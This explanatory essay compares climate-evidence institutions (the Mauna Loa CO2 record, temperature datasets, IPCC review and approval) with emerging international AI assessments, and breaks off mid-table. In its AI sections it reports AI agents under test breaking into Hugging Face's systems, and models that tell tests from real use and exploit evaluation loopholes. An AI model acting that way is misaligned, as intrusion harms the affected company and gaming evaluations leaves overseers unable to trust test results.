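# Climate records and the IPCC as a model for shared evidence about AI

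## What do people mean by "an IPCC for AI"?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses research on climate change. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988, and its members are governments. Scientists write its reports for governments by reading published studies and judging how well the evidence supports each claim. They do no new research for the reports. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) counts six large assessment reports in 37 years, each closely tied to high-level climate policy.

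Delegates at climate talks disagree about who should cut emissions and who should pay, but they can mostly argue from the same temperature series and IPCC reports. Since at least 2018, politicians and researchers have asked for "an IPCC for AI". They want governments to have data, studies and assessments of AI that all sides are willing to argue from.

Two international assessments of AI now exist, the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) and the reports of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), so in a literal sense there is already an IPCC for AI. But the IPCC is only one part of the arrangement that people admire in climate policy, and people who use the phrase "an IPCC for AI" tend to conflate four separate layers.

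### Measurements, datasets, assessment, negotiation

Measurements form the bottom level. Instruments on Mauna Loa in Hawaii have recorded the carbon dioxide in the air since 1958, and thermometers on land, ships and buoys record temperature. The closest equivalents in AI are test results and counts. A tester can record a model's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to compare models. A researcher can work out a model's training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

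Single temperature readings are not much use on their own, because thermometers differ, get moved and break. Climate researchers correct the readings and combine them into an observational record, which is a long series for one quantity with documented methods. Readers can then compare one year with another. AI has public trend data, meaning published figures on how computing power, cost, test scores and revenue change over time. Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a database of models and their training compute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a series that tracks the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

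The next layer is assessment, the IPCC's own work, in which appointed experts judge what the existing research shows. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, rightly separates assessment from modelling, noting that many groups build climate models independently and the IPCC synthesises across them. The Safety Report and the UN Panel's reports are the equivalent assessments for AI.

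Negotiation is another separate job, which countries do under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a 1992 treaty. Its members meet every year and reached the Paris Agreement under it in 2015. The IPCC supplies these negotiations with evidence and has no power to bind anyone, but the timing of its reports still matters to them. Many of the IPCC's nearly 200 member countries want its next major report in time for a UN climate summit in 2028, but in October 2026 the IPCC suspended a week of difficult talks about it, according to AFP's *UN climate panel head wants swift end to deadlock over key scientific report* (2026).

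AI has no single negotiating forum of that standing. It has a series of summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and India. It also has the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, and a special summit on AI safety that Barbados and the UN co-hosted in Bridgetown that November. At the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

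One AI figure shows how the layers build on each other. According to UN News' *'The science is here'*, the UN Panel's report of July 2026 puts the United States' share of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers at 75 per cent, and China's at 15 per cent. The Panel took these shares from recent estimates (datasets), put them in a report (assessment), and presented the report to governments in Geneva a few days later (negotiation). The underlying measurements are harder to identify, because no outsider has an instrument that measures the computing power inside a data centre. People who make such estimates therefore depend heavily on what the owners choose to announce.

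### Who asked for an IPCC for AI

It is unclear who first made the comparison, but an early example came from Nicolas Miailhe, founder of the think tank The Future Society. In a January talk at Harvard, probably in 2018, he called for an "Intergovernmental Panel on AI" to which scientists around the world would contribute, according to Gundersen's *The Rise of AI and the Need for Global Governance*. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed such a panel in March 2018, when he released France's AI strategy. Canada and France announced a joint plan for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence on 7 June. In November, Macron promised to lead the creation of "an equivalent of the renowned IPCC for artificial intelligence" (*IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*, 2018). Chivot's *French Proposal for an "IPCC of AI"* argued in December that the idea would set back global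 cooperation.

These early proposals had rather different aims. Miailhe (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, wanted "a solid base of facts and benchmarks against which to measure progress", which sounds like datasets as much as assessment. Miailhe also credited the IPCC with laying the foundation for climate governance up to the Paris Agreement, and hoped that an AI panel would do the same for AI. Macron wanted ethical reflection alongside the science, with support from UNESCO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

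The mandate that the Prime Minister of Canada published for the joint panel was looser still. The panel would write assessments when its members asked for them, but it would also convene international AI initiatives, share best practices, and "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI". The IPCC has no task like the last one, because it does not exist to promote a technology. *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020) reported that by January 2020 the planned panel had become the Global Partnership on AI. The article described the IPCC as a body that recommends possible responses to the climate crisis, but the IPCC sets out what different responses would do and leaves the choice to governments. This mistake is common, and it shows how easily people confuse assessment with negotiation.

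Later proposals came closer to the real IPCC. In *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Kohler, Oberholzer and Zahn urged Switzerland to back a scientific UN panel that would assess the rise of AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a "Commission on Frontier AI" that would convene experts to rigorously assess topics such as dual-use capabilities and the effects of regulation on innovation. "Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The commission was modelled on the IPCC and the equivalent panels for biodiversity and the ozone layer.

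### The two assessments that now exist

The Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where attending governments asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. An interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024, and the first full report followed in January 2025. The field moved too quickly for one report a year, so the team added shorter "Key Updates" on 15 October and 25 November 2025, as PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) explains. The second full report, the latest edition, appeared on 3 February 2026.

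More than 100 experts contributed to that second report, and a team of over 30 wrote it. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one member of an advisory panel. The list of countries in Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) includes China but not the United States, a notable gap because American companies build many of the frontier models. The panel gave only technical feedback on the draft, and the writers kept full discretion over the content. They make no specific policy recommendations. In 2026 they also narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped topics such as bias, privacy and copyright, partly to leave room for the UN Panel.

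The UN Panel is newer and broader. The General Assembly created it with resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Bengio also co-chairs it, with Maria Ressa of the Philippines, so the two assessments are less independent than their separate mandates suggest.

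The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The United Nations (2026) lists seven domains in the preliminary report, including the science of AI, its economic effects, human rights, culture and child safety. The Panel's remit excludes military uses. Its reports are meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. In this respect, both AI bodies differ from the IPCC, whose member governments approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line.

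The UN Panel has also issued two short "thematic briefs" since July. The earlier one, from 21 September 2026, covers an incident over the summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says the incident combined three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat that uncertainty as evidence that such systems will stay controllable.

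The November brief covers what countries need to benefit from AI. Its main conclusion, as reported in Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), is that a country need not build frontier models; it can use existing systems, adapt openly available ones, or build narrower tools. According to the brief, models also perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, so a good score in English may be a poor guide to performance in other languages. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* notes that test sets developed with native speakers let countries check performance for themselves.

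### The evidence dilemma

Both groups of assessors describe the same problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to judge. A government that acts early may entrench a measure that does not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people open to serious harm. The UN Panel gives more weight to the risk of delay. It says policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to use it. At the launch in July, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, went further and told governments not to wait. His position depends on a judgement about which mistake would be worse, which the dilemma alone does not settle.

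In 2025, for example, several AI companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, though nobody had shown that they would. The companies released the models with additional safeguards, which they had to choose without knowing how large the danger was. Testing has since become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

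Climate negotiators have faced a similar problem, since the planet keeps warming while they wait for certainty. But each year of delay at least added another year of readings, in the same units, to an existing record. It is much less clear that a year of waiting adds as much to what governments know about AI, because the models, the tests and the companies' disclosures may all have changed by the end of it.

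A better panel could not fix this by itself, because assessors work from research that others have done. If the measurements are limited, or come mainly from the companies that sell the systems, even an excellent assessment can only describe the gap. AI already has assessments and a good deal of negotiation, though the negotiation has no settled forum yet. The comparison with climate therefore depends on which of the four layers AI has and which it lacks, a more specific question than whether AI should have its own IPCC.

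## How did carbon dioxide and temperature measurements become a record that critics could test?

Measurements and datasets took the longest of the four layers to build. The carbon dioxide record began in 1958 with one chemist who thought the existing methods were too crude. The temperature record uses readings that weather services took for their own purposes, and outsiders first had access to nearly all of those readings in 2011. Critics have since recalculated global temperature from scratch, and some have found real mistakes. They could do this because several groups calculate the same quantity separately and publish their methods. Those groups depend heavily on government money, and governments have often come close to cutting it off.

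### Carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa

In the mid-1950s nobody had reliable figures for the carbon dioxide in the air. Fifteen stations in Scandinavia measured it, but their readings varied from day to day because a forest, factory or flock of sheep upwind could change them. One expert thought it "almost hopeless" to estimate the total this way, according to *Money for Keeling* (2024), a history from the American Institute of Physics.

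Charles David Keeling, a young researcher at the California Institute of Technology, thought he could do better. He adapted a manometer, an instrument that measures gas pressure, from a design in a 1916 paper, and sampled the air in wild places around California. Away from cities and other sources he kept getting almost the same value, about 310 parts per million (ppm), as Sundquist and Keeling recount in *The Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record* (2009). (The second author is his son Ralph, who now runs the programme.)

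The background was so stable that even a slow rise would show. Keeling moved to the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego. The International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme of 1957 and 1958, funded the instruments he put in Antarctica and on the volcano Mauna Loa. The Mauna Loa site is about 3,400 metres up, amid miles of bare lava with no plants to absorb carbon dioxide. The first reading there, on 29 March 1958, was 313 ppm, according to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026).

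A carbon dioxide reading of 413 parts per million (ppm) means 413 molecules of carbon dioxide in every million molecules of dry air. Adding water vapour until it made up 3 per cent of the air would lower the figure to about 401 ppm without removing any carbon dioxide. That drop is larger than the difference in carbon dioxide between the northern and southern hemispheres, so the operators dry the air before they measure it.

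Keeling's analyser shone infrared light through a stream of air. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared, so less light got through when the air held more of it. The output was a line on a paper chart, which Keeling could interpret only by comparing it with the line from a gas of known composition. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency that runs the observatory, later used an infrared analyser too, which its staff checked against two reference gases every hour. In 2019 they replaced it with a laser instrument, which times how quickly light fades in a mirrored chamber and also needs reference gases.

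Tans and Thoning (2008), in *How CO2 is Measured*, explain how the conversion works. About every two weeks, NOAA staff run five cylinders of air through the analyser, with known values from about 350 to 430 ppm. They compare each one with a further cylinder, the reference gas, and note the difference in output, d. Then they fit a curve that turns any difference into a carbon dioxide value, x:

x = c₀ + c₁d + c₂d²

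For the next two weeks, staff measure the reference gas for five minutes every hour and use the curve to convert the difference between it and the outside air into a carbon dioxide concentration. A small drift in the analyser affects both gases, so the error mostly cancels. Staff also run two "target" cylinders through the system as if their contents were unknown. An incorrect reading reveals a fault in the calibration.

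The values of the known cylinders trace back to 15 primary cylinders, which NOAA measures about every year and a half using only pressure, volume and temperature. Staff let air from a primary cylinder into a vessel of about six litres and calculate the amount of gas. They then freeze out the carbon dioxide with liquid nitrogen, measure it in a much smaller vessel, and correct for the nitrous oxide that freezes with it. The ratio of the two amounts gives the cylinder's value, to an accuracy of about 0.10 ppm.

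These 15 cylinders define a scale that laboratories around the world share under the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). Scripps maintained the scale until 1995, and NOAA has maintained it since. The central laboratory calibrates thousands of cylinders against it, many of them for other laboratories, so that readings from different countries are comparable. Staff recall the reference cylinders when about a fifth of the air is left and measure them again. If a cylinder's concentration has drifted, they can recalculate the air values from the stored voltages.

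Even a perfectly calibrated instrument can sample air that local conditions have altered. Around midday, warm wind blows up the slope from forests that have been absorbing carbon dioxide, so NOAA leaves the hours from 11am to 7pm out of the background average. It also leaves out any hour in which the five-minute readings have a standard deviation above 0.30 ppm, and most hours that differ from the one before by more than 0.25 ppm. In 2014 only 38 per cent of hours passed every test. The rules are public, and the hourly file keeps the rejected hours, each marked with a letter for the reason, so a critic who disagrees with the rules can apply different ones.

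Some critics have argued that a volcano is an absurd place to measure carbon dioxide. Skeptical Science, a website that answers objections to climate science, quotes Andrew Walden, who pointed to a vent thirty miles away that emits 3.3 million tonnes of the gas a year. Keeling knew about volcanic gas from the start because it showed up as spikes on the charts. The same long-term rise in Antarctica answers the critics better, because Hawaiian volcanoes could hardly be responsible for it there.

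Keeling made one serious mistake. His reference gases were mixtures of carbon dioxide and nitrogen, and in the early 1970s a comparison of several different analysers showed that the oxygen in real air affected the reading. Scripps had to raise every value in the record by 2.5 to 4 ppm, which was more than two years' growth at the time. The error had affected all years in a similar way, so the growth hardly changed, and Sundquist and Keeling note that earlier conclusions survived for that reason. Repeated measurements with the same equipment could never have exposed the mistake.

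This is a good reason to run two programmes on one mountain. NOAA began its series in May 1974, and Scripps kept using a different calibration scale, a different analyser and different rules for choosing background air. From 1974 to 2019 their monthly averages differed by 0.07 ppm on average. The gap has sometimes been wider lately. For 2023, NOAA reports 421.08 ppm and Scripps 420.8 ppm. But that gap is small compared with the annual rise, which is now more than 2 ppm, so the two programmes agree on the trend.

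Carbon dioxide averaged 315.98 ppm in 1959, the first full year of measurements, according to NOAA (2024), whose file uses Scripps data for the years before its own series. *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026*, by Betts, Jones and colleagues, gives the 2025 average in the Scripps series as 427.0 ppm. That is a rise of 111 ppm, or 35 per cent, in 66 years. The rise has sped up, from an average of 0.86 ppm a year in the 1960s to 2.61 ppm a year since 2020.

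Measurements from one mountain, Mauna Loa, can represent the whole planet because carbon dioxide stays in the air long enough to mix. NOAA finds that its concentration is rising at about the same rate everywhere, and that emissions anywhere raise the level everywhere within about a year. This mixing also allows some checks on what countries report. For 2025, *Global Carbon Budget 2026* gives a worldwide average of 425.6 ppm, only 1.4 ppm below the Mauna Loa figure.

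### From thermometers to a global average

Global temperature is much harder to measure than carbon dioxide, because temperature differs from one valley to the next. A global figure needs thousands of stations, and over a century stations open, close, move and change their equipment. If researchers averaged the raw readings, these changes could hide the warming.

In a simple example, station A has a long-term average of 15.0°C and reads 15.8°C this year, while station B, in the hills, averages 5.0°C and reads 5.6°C. The plain average of the two readings is 10.7°C. If station B closes, the average jumps to 15.8°C, a rise of more than five degrees with no change in the weather.

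Researchers avoid this by using anomalies. An anomaly is the difference between a reading and the average for the same place and season in a reference period, often thirty years long. Station A's anomaly is 0.8°C and station B's is 0.6°C, so their average is 0.7°C. When station B closes, the average rises only to 0.8°C, which no longer looks like a heatwave. Anomalies also tend to be similar over long distances. A hilltop is usually colder than the town below it, but an unusually warm month tends to be unusually warm in both.

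Anomalies do not correct for a station move. Suppose station A read 1.0°C warmer than its neighbours when it was in the town centre, but only 0.4°C warmer after it moved to an airfield. If the neighbours did not warm at that moment, the move is the likely cause, and analysts lower the earlier readings by 0.6°C to match the later ones. Most groups make this correction before calculating anomalies. NOAA's software compares each station with many neighbours and looks for sudden shifts, so it can detect moves that nobody recorded.

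Taken together, these corrections reduce the estimate of total warming since the nineteenth century. They increase the long-term trend somewhat over land but reduce it by more over the sea. Sailors used to measure the temperature of water they had hauled up in buckets, and the water cooled on the way, so the uncorrected figures make the early decades look too cold. It is reasonable to be suspicious of corrections made by the same scientists who report the warming, but their net effect is hard to reconcile with the idea that scientists use them to exaggerate it.

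The next step corrects for the uneven spread of weather stations, which are common in Europe and the United States but scarce in the Arctic. In the simplest method, researchers divide the globe into boxes, for example five degrees of latitude by five of longitude, and average the anomalies within each box, so that having forty stations instead of two gives a box no extra weight.

But boxes near the poles are smaller, because lines of longitude converge. A box's area is roughly proportional to the cosine of its latitude, so a box at 60 degrees has about half the area of one at the equator. If the equatorial box has an anomaly of 0.4°C and the one at 60 degrees has an anomaly of 1.0°C, a plain average gives 0.7°C. Weighting by area gives (1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.0) ÷ 1.5, which is 0.6°C.

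The main datasets differ most in how they handle boxes with no readings. HadCRUT comes from the UK's Met Office and the University of East Anglia, and GISTEMP comes from NASA. NOAA and Berkeley Earth, a Californian nonprofit, each make their own series. Another kind of dataset, called a reanalysis, is made by feeding many types of weather observations into a forecasting model, which calculates the temperature everywhere. The best known is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

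| Dataset | Usual reference period | What it does about gaps |
|---|---|---|
| HadCRUT5 | 1961–1990 | Estimates values near existing readings and leaves out the remotest areas |
| GISTEMP (NASA) | 1951–1980 | Lets a station inform areas up to 1,200 km away |
| NOAAGlobalTemp | 1901–2000 | Reconstructs missing areas from learned patterns |
| Berkeley Earth | 1951–1980 | Interpolates statistically, with more weight on reliable and nearby stations |
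| ERA5 | 1991–2020 | Calculates all areas with a weather model |

Two agencies can announce different numbers for the same year and still agree, because they use different reference periods. To compare datasets, the WMO expresses each one relative to the average for 1850–1900. WMO (2026) combined eight datasets and found that 2025 was 1.44°C warmer than that average, give or take 0.13°C. 2025 was the third warmest year in six of the datasets and the second warmest in the other two. The six included the European and British series, according to Reuters' *2025 among world's three hottest years on record, WMO says* (2026). In all eight, 2023, 2024 and 2025 were the three warmest years, and the past eleven years were the eleven warmest. The datasets differ on gaps of a few hundredths of a degree between recent years, and much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the nineteenth century, when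 thermometers were scarce.

The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than eight separate confirmations would be, because most of the datasets draw on the same pool of station readings and several share the same sea temperatures. It is strong evidence that the calculations are sound, but weaker evidence that the readings are accurate. In 2013, Gilbert Compo and colleagues checked the readings separately by reconstructing land temperatures from air pressure, sea temperatures and a weather model, without using any land thermometers. They still found most of the same warming.

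Outsiders have improved the record too. In 2007 Stephen McIntyre, a retired Canadian mining consultant and persistent critic of climate scientists, noticed an odd shift at the year 2000 in NASA's temperature figures for the United States. NASA had joined two versions of the data that did not match. Correcting the error lowered the American temperatures from 2000 on by about 0.15°C and barely changed the global figure. NASA released its computer code the following month.

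A few years later Kevin Cowtan, a crystallographer at the University of York, and Robert Way, a doctoral student, found an error in the other direction. The HadCRUT series then omitted much of the Arctic, which was warming fastest, so it understated recent warming. Its makers later began to fill such gaps.

### Weather data had a price

A critic needs the station readings to test a temperature series properly, and those belonged to national weather services. American federal data were free for anyone to use, but many European services had to earn part of their budget by selling data and forecasts. They objected when private companies got the same data free through the international exchange and then competed with them for customers.

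The WMO's members settled this dispute in 1995 with a compromise, Resolution 40. It defined a set of "essential" data that members must exchange free and without restriction, including reports from the stations needed for a good picture of the climate. Members could set conditions on "additional" data, such as a ban on commercial resale, but researchers were supposed to get it free for non-commercial work. The compromise kept the exchange going. It also left some scientists with readings they could use but not share, which became a serious problem once critics asked to see them.

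In 2021 WMO members replaced Resolution 40 with a single policy for weather, climate, water, oceans, ice and the composition of the air. Members must now share "core" data free of charge and with no conditions on use, and should share "recommended" data. They also agreed on a minimum network of stations that every country should run, and a new fund helps poor countries pay for it. The WMO cannot force anyone to comply. The broader rule came 26 years after the first compromise, even though temperature and pressure readings are much less commercially sensitive than the inner workings of an AI model.

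### The East Anglia emails

The Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia compiled the land half of HadCRUT. It had collected readings from weather services around the world since the late 1970s, some of them under agreements that restricted redistribution. Critics, McIntyre among them, asked for the data. The unit refused, citing the agreements, though it could find only a few of them. It also no longer had all the original readings, because it had discarded some in the 1980s for lack of storage space. (The national services still had theirs.)

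The unit had another reason for refusing besides the agreements. In 2005 its director, Phil Jones, had asked one critic why he should hand over data to somebody whose aim was to find something wrong with it. A tired scientist could understandably feel this way about hostile requests, but it is indefensible as a policy, because the main purpose of outside checks is to find something wrong. In July 2009 the critics organised a campaign, and the unit received dozens of freedom of information requests within a few days.

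That November somebody broke into the university's server and published more than a thousand emails, three weeks before a UN climate summit in Copenhagen. The police never identified the culprit. The most notorious email described a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in temperatures estimated from tree rings, which some researchers use for periods before thermometers existed. After about 1960 certain tree rings suggested cooling while thermometers showed warming. For the cover of a WMO report, Jones had replaced that part of the tree-ring curve with thermometer data.

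The university asked Muir Russell, a former senior civil servant, to lead a review, which reported in July 2010. The review did not doubt the scientists' honesty, but it found a consistent failure to be properly open and called the graph on the WMO cover misleading. It said the unit should have published a clear list of the stations it used.

The review's most useful step was to try the calculation itself. The team downloaded station readings from public archives in the United States, wrote its own program and produced a global land temperature curve in less than two days. The curve closely matched the unit's. The review concluded that the unit had not been in a position to withhold the data or tamper with it, because any competent researcher could get most of the readings elsewhere.

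Not everyone accepted the review. The university had commissioned and paid for it, and a parliamentary committee complained in 2011 that the team had not fully investigated whether Jones or others had deleted emails to avoid disclosure. The rebuild also did not cover tree rings, the subject of many of the worst emails. But it is very strong evidence for the thermometer record, because a reader who distrusted Russell could download the same files and repeat the work without having to judge anyone's character.

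The unit released almost all the remaining station data in July 2011, after Britain's Information Commissioner had ruled against the university. The exceptions were 19 stations in Poland, whose weather service had refused permission.

### A sceptic's rebuild

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, was among those who doubted the existing work. He thought researchers might have picked unrepresentative stations, their corrections might have added warming to the record, and growing cities might have heated the thermometers. In 2010 he and his daughter Elizabeth started the project that became Berkeley Earth. About a quarter of its early money came from a foundation of Charles Koch, who had funded opponents of climate policy and whose company has large oil interests.

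The team used records from about 39,000 stations, several times as many as earlier groups. Unlike those groups, it handled station moves by splitting a record at each break and treating the pieces as separate stations, so it did not have to decide how large a correction to make. To test the effect of cities, it compared very rural stations with the full set.

In October 2011 the team announced that land temperatures had risen by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, in line with the earlier datasets. Cities had made no noticeable difference to the global trend. Muller had changed his mind, and the WMO now uses Berkeley Earth's series alongside the others.

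Muller went further in 2012, announcing that humans were almost entirely the cause of the warming. His argument for this was much weaker, since it relied mainly on how well a curve based on carbon dioxide and volcanic eruptions fitted the temperatures. Judith Curry, a climate scientist who had worked on the earlier papers, declined to co-author the paper that made it. Other studies provide far better evidence for a human cause.

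Anthony Watts, an American blogger who had campaigned about badly placed thermometers, promised in March 2011 to accept whatever Berkeley Earth found. But when the team publicised its results before peer review, he objected to both the timing and the methods. An open record cannot make everyone agree, but it means that a critic has to name a particular station, correction or formula, and that other people can then check whether the complaint makes any difference.

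### Who pays for the readings

Keeling's programme nearly ended in its first year. By November 1958 the Geophysical Year money was running out, and a colleague, Hans Suess, gave up about $10,000 of his own research funds to keep the programme going. After Congress cut the science budget in the 1960s, Keeling had to stop the continuous measurements in Antarctica, and the Mauna Loa instrument broke down in the spring of 1964, when there were too few staff to maintain it, leaving a permanent gap in the record.

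Keeling's funding remained insecure despite his success. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research, wanted discoveries, and its officials told him that they would not pay for "routine monitoring" indefinitely. One funding agreement with the Department of Energy required two new discoveries a year. When Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, the department planned to stop paying for carbon dioxide monitoring, but it backed down after hearings led by Al Gore, then a congressman. The funding at stake was barely $200,000 a year, according to AIP.

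For much of the 1970s and 1980s, officials also wanted NOAA to take over the work alone, since two sets of measurements on one mountain seemed wasteful. Keeling insisted that the record was important enough to justify both. He was right, because the record is credible partly because the two sets differ by only 0.07 ppm, and nobody could have calculated that difference without the second programme.

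Funding trouble continued under his son, Ralph Keeling, who had received about $700,000 a year until the NSF stopped its share, which left him with about $350,000, according to Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements*. In 2013 he asked the public for donations. Eric and Wendy Schmidt later gave $500,000 over five years, as Scientific American's *"Keeling Curve" CO2-Monitoring Project Draws a Decent Donation* reported. Ralph Keeling has since brought together scientists from other fields who want steadier support for long records, according to Revkin's *A Vital Challenge*.

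The cuts of 2025 and 2026 go well beyond one programme. In March 2025 NOAA reduced its weather balloon launches because layoffs had left it short of staff, according to Pillion (2025), in *NOAA Cuts Weather Balloon Launches Due to Staff Shortages After DOGE Layoffs*. Balloon readings go into the reanalyses, so fewer launches mean less data for them. The Trump administration also shut down a government climate information website, which former staff have rebuilt, according to Neuman (2026), in *Ex-NOAA employees re-create a valuable climate data site shut down by Trump*. Ships and sensors are harder for volunteers to replace than a website.

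Federal support for ocean measurements has changed from month to month. In early June 2026, Hammerschlag reported in *Scientists lose critical climate monitoring in oceans along nation's coastlines* (2026), the administration was dismantling a $386 million network of ocean sensors. By the end of the month Congress had rescued one federally funded ocean research network, but others remained at risk, according to Mulkey's *One federal research network got a reprieve. Others may not* (2026). Scripps also builds robots that drift through the world's oceans and take measurements. In late August federal funding for that programme was about to end, according to Kay and Murga's *San Diego researchers are about to lose a way to track climate* (2026).

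The Mauna Loa observatory is still operating, but at reduced capacity. Lava from an eruption in November 2022 buried the access road, and both programmes measured from a neighbouring volcano, Maunakea, until NOAA staff flew in by helicopter and installed solar power. The road reopened in 2026, but only essential work continues while NOAA plans renovations. The administration's proposed budget for the fiscal year starting in October 2026 would cut the observatory's funding, and Scientific American's *Carbon dioxide levels in the atmosphere just hit a 'depressing' new record* (2026) warned that it might have to close. Measurements continued in summer 2026, and in early August NOAA's *Trends in Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* (2026) gave the July average as 429.12 ppm.

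## How does the IPCC turn the record into findings that governments accept, and have they moved treaties?

A temperature series shows how much the planet has warmed, but not why it warmed or what it would take to stop the warming. Tens of thousands of studies address those questions, and IPCC authors assess them for delegates who have no time to read them. Governments then agree on the wording of the summary, which makes it hard for them to disown the findings later. Critics distrust the reports largely because governments have this say in the wording.

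### From outline to approved text

The IPCC works in cycles of about seven years. Each cycle produces three main reports, on the physical science, the impacts of climate change and mitigation (cutting emissions), followed by a synthesis of all three. A single report can take three to four years, according to the IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing for a workshop on its methods. The physical science report of August 2021 is typical.

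The report started with a meeting at which scientists proposed an outline. Governments agreed the outline in September 2017, before anyone had written a chapter, so they had a say in which questions the report would cover. They could also nominate authors, as could observer organisations and the IPCC's Bureau, the scientists whom governments elect to lead each cycle. There are usually five or six nominees for each place. The Bureau members of the three working groups chose the authors at a two-day meeting in January 2018.

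The IPCC lists 234 experts from 64 countries, all volunteers. Thirty-one coordinated the chapters, 167 wrote sections as lead authors, and 36 review editors checked that the writers took outside comments seriously. About 41 per cent came from developing countries or former communist economies, and 63 per cent had never worked on an IPCC report before.

The 198 people who wrote the chapters began with a rough draft for internal use. They then sent a First Order Draft to outside experts, who sign up by declaring their own expertise, so a well-informed critic can take part. The Second Order Draft and a first version of the Summary for Policymakers went to both experts and governments. Governments also commented on the final draft of the summary. According to an IPCC (2024) fact sheet, the three rounds brought in 23,462, 51,387 and 3,158 comments, or 78,007 in total. That is nearly 400 for each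 chapter writer.

Authors must reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts and give a reason when they reject one. Reviewers may not quote the drafts while the report is in preparation, but the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies with the final report. Beurtey counts 1,891 individual reviewers and 47 governments in an infographic.

The report cites about 14,000 publications (13,487 without duplicates, according to Chavelli's *Review of the references of the WG1 contribution to the AR6*). Its authors could use only papers that journals had accepted by the end of January 2021, so the report was already six months behind the research when it came out, a delay that hardly matters for climate science.

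The full report runs to about 2,500 pages and the summary to about 30. According to IPCC (2024), governments "approve" the summary, meaning that delegates discuss every line with the scientists who drafted it until they agree. Governments only "accept" the chapters, meaning that they endorse them as comprehensive, objective and balanced without debating the text. The scientists are there to make sure that any new wording in the summary still matches the chapters. Afterwards they may adjust the chapters slightly for consistency with the summary, a step known as "trickle-back".

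The 2021 session took place online over two weeks. The Panel tries to decide everything by consensus and has almost always managed it, so one determined government can hold up a sentence for hours. But the approved text has unusual standing, because a government that has agreed to every line cannot easily dismiss it as the scientists' invention. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2026), in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, write that negotiators under the UN climate convention do not usually question this consensus.

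### How sure is "very likely"?

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the two scales IPCC authors use to grade their findings, confidence and likelihood. The confidence scale has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose a level by judging the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how far the studies agree. Only the likelihood scale uses percentages, and authors use it when they can put a probability on a finding.

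| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The 2021 report, for example, gives a best estimate that the planet would eventually warm by 3°C if carbon dioxide doubled. It rates a range of 2.5 to 4°C "likely" and a range of 2 to 5°C "very likely". The second range is rated more likely only because it covers more possibilities.

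A shared scale makes authors use these words more consistently, but it cannot guarantee that ministers or other readers will understand them as intended. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* describes eight experiments with 4,150 participants. When a negative term such as "unlikely" described a low probability, participants thought that scientists agreed less and that the claim had less evidence behind it than when an equivalent positive term described the same probability.

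### Human influence, from 1990 to 2021

The IPCC took about three decades to state without qualification that people cause global warming. Temperature measurements alone could not establish the cause. Researchers had to test whether the warming matched what well-tested models produce when they include greenhouse gases and other human influences, and whether any plausible alternative could explain it (IPCC, 2007). A brighter sun, for instance, should warm both the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere, but the stratosphere has cooled while the lower atmosphere has warmed.

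| Report | Finding |
|---|---|
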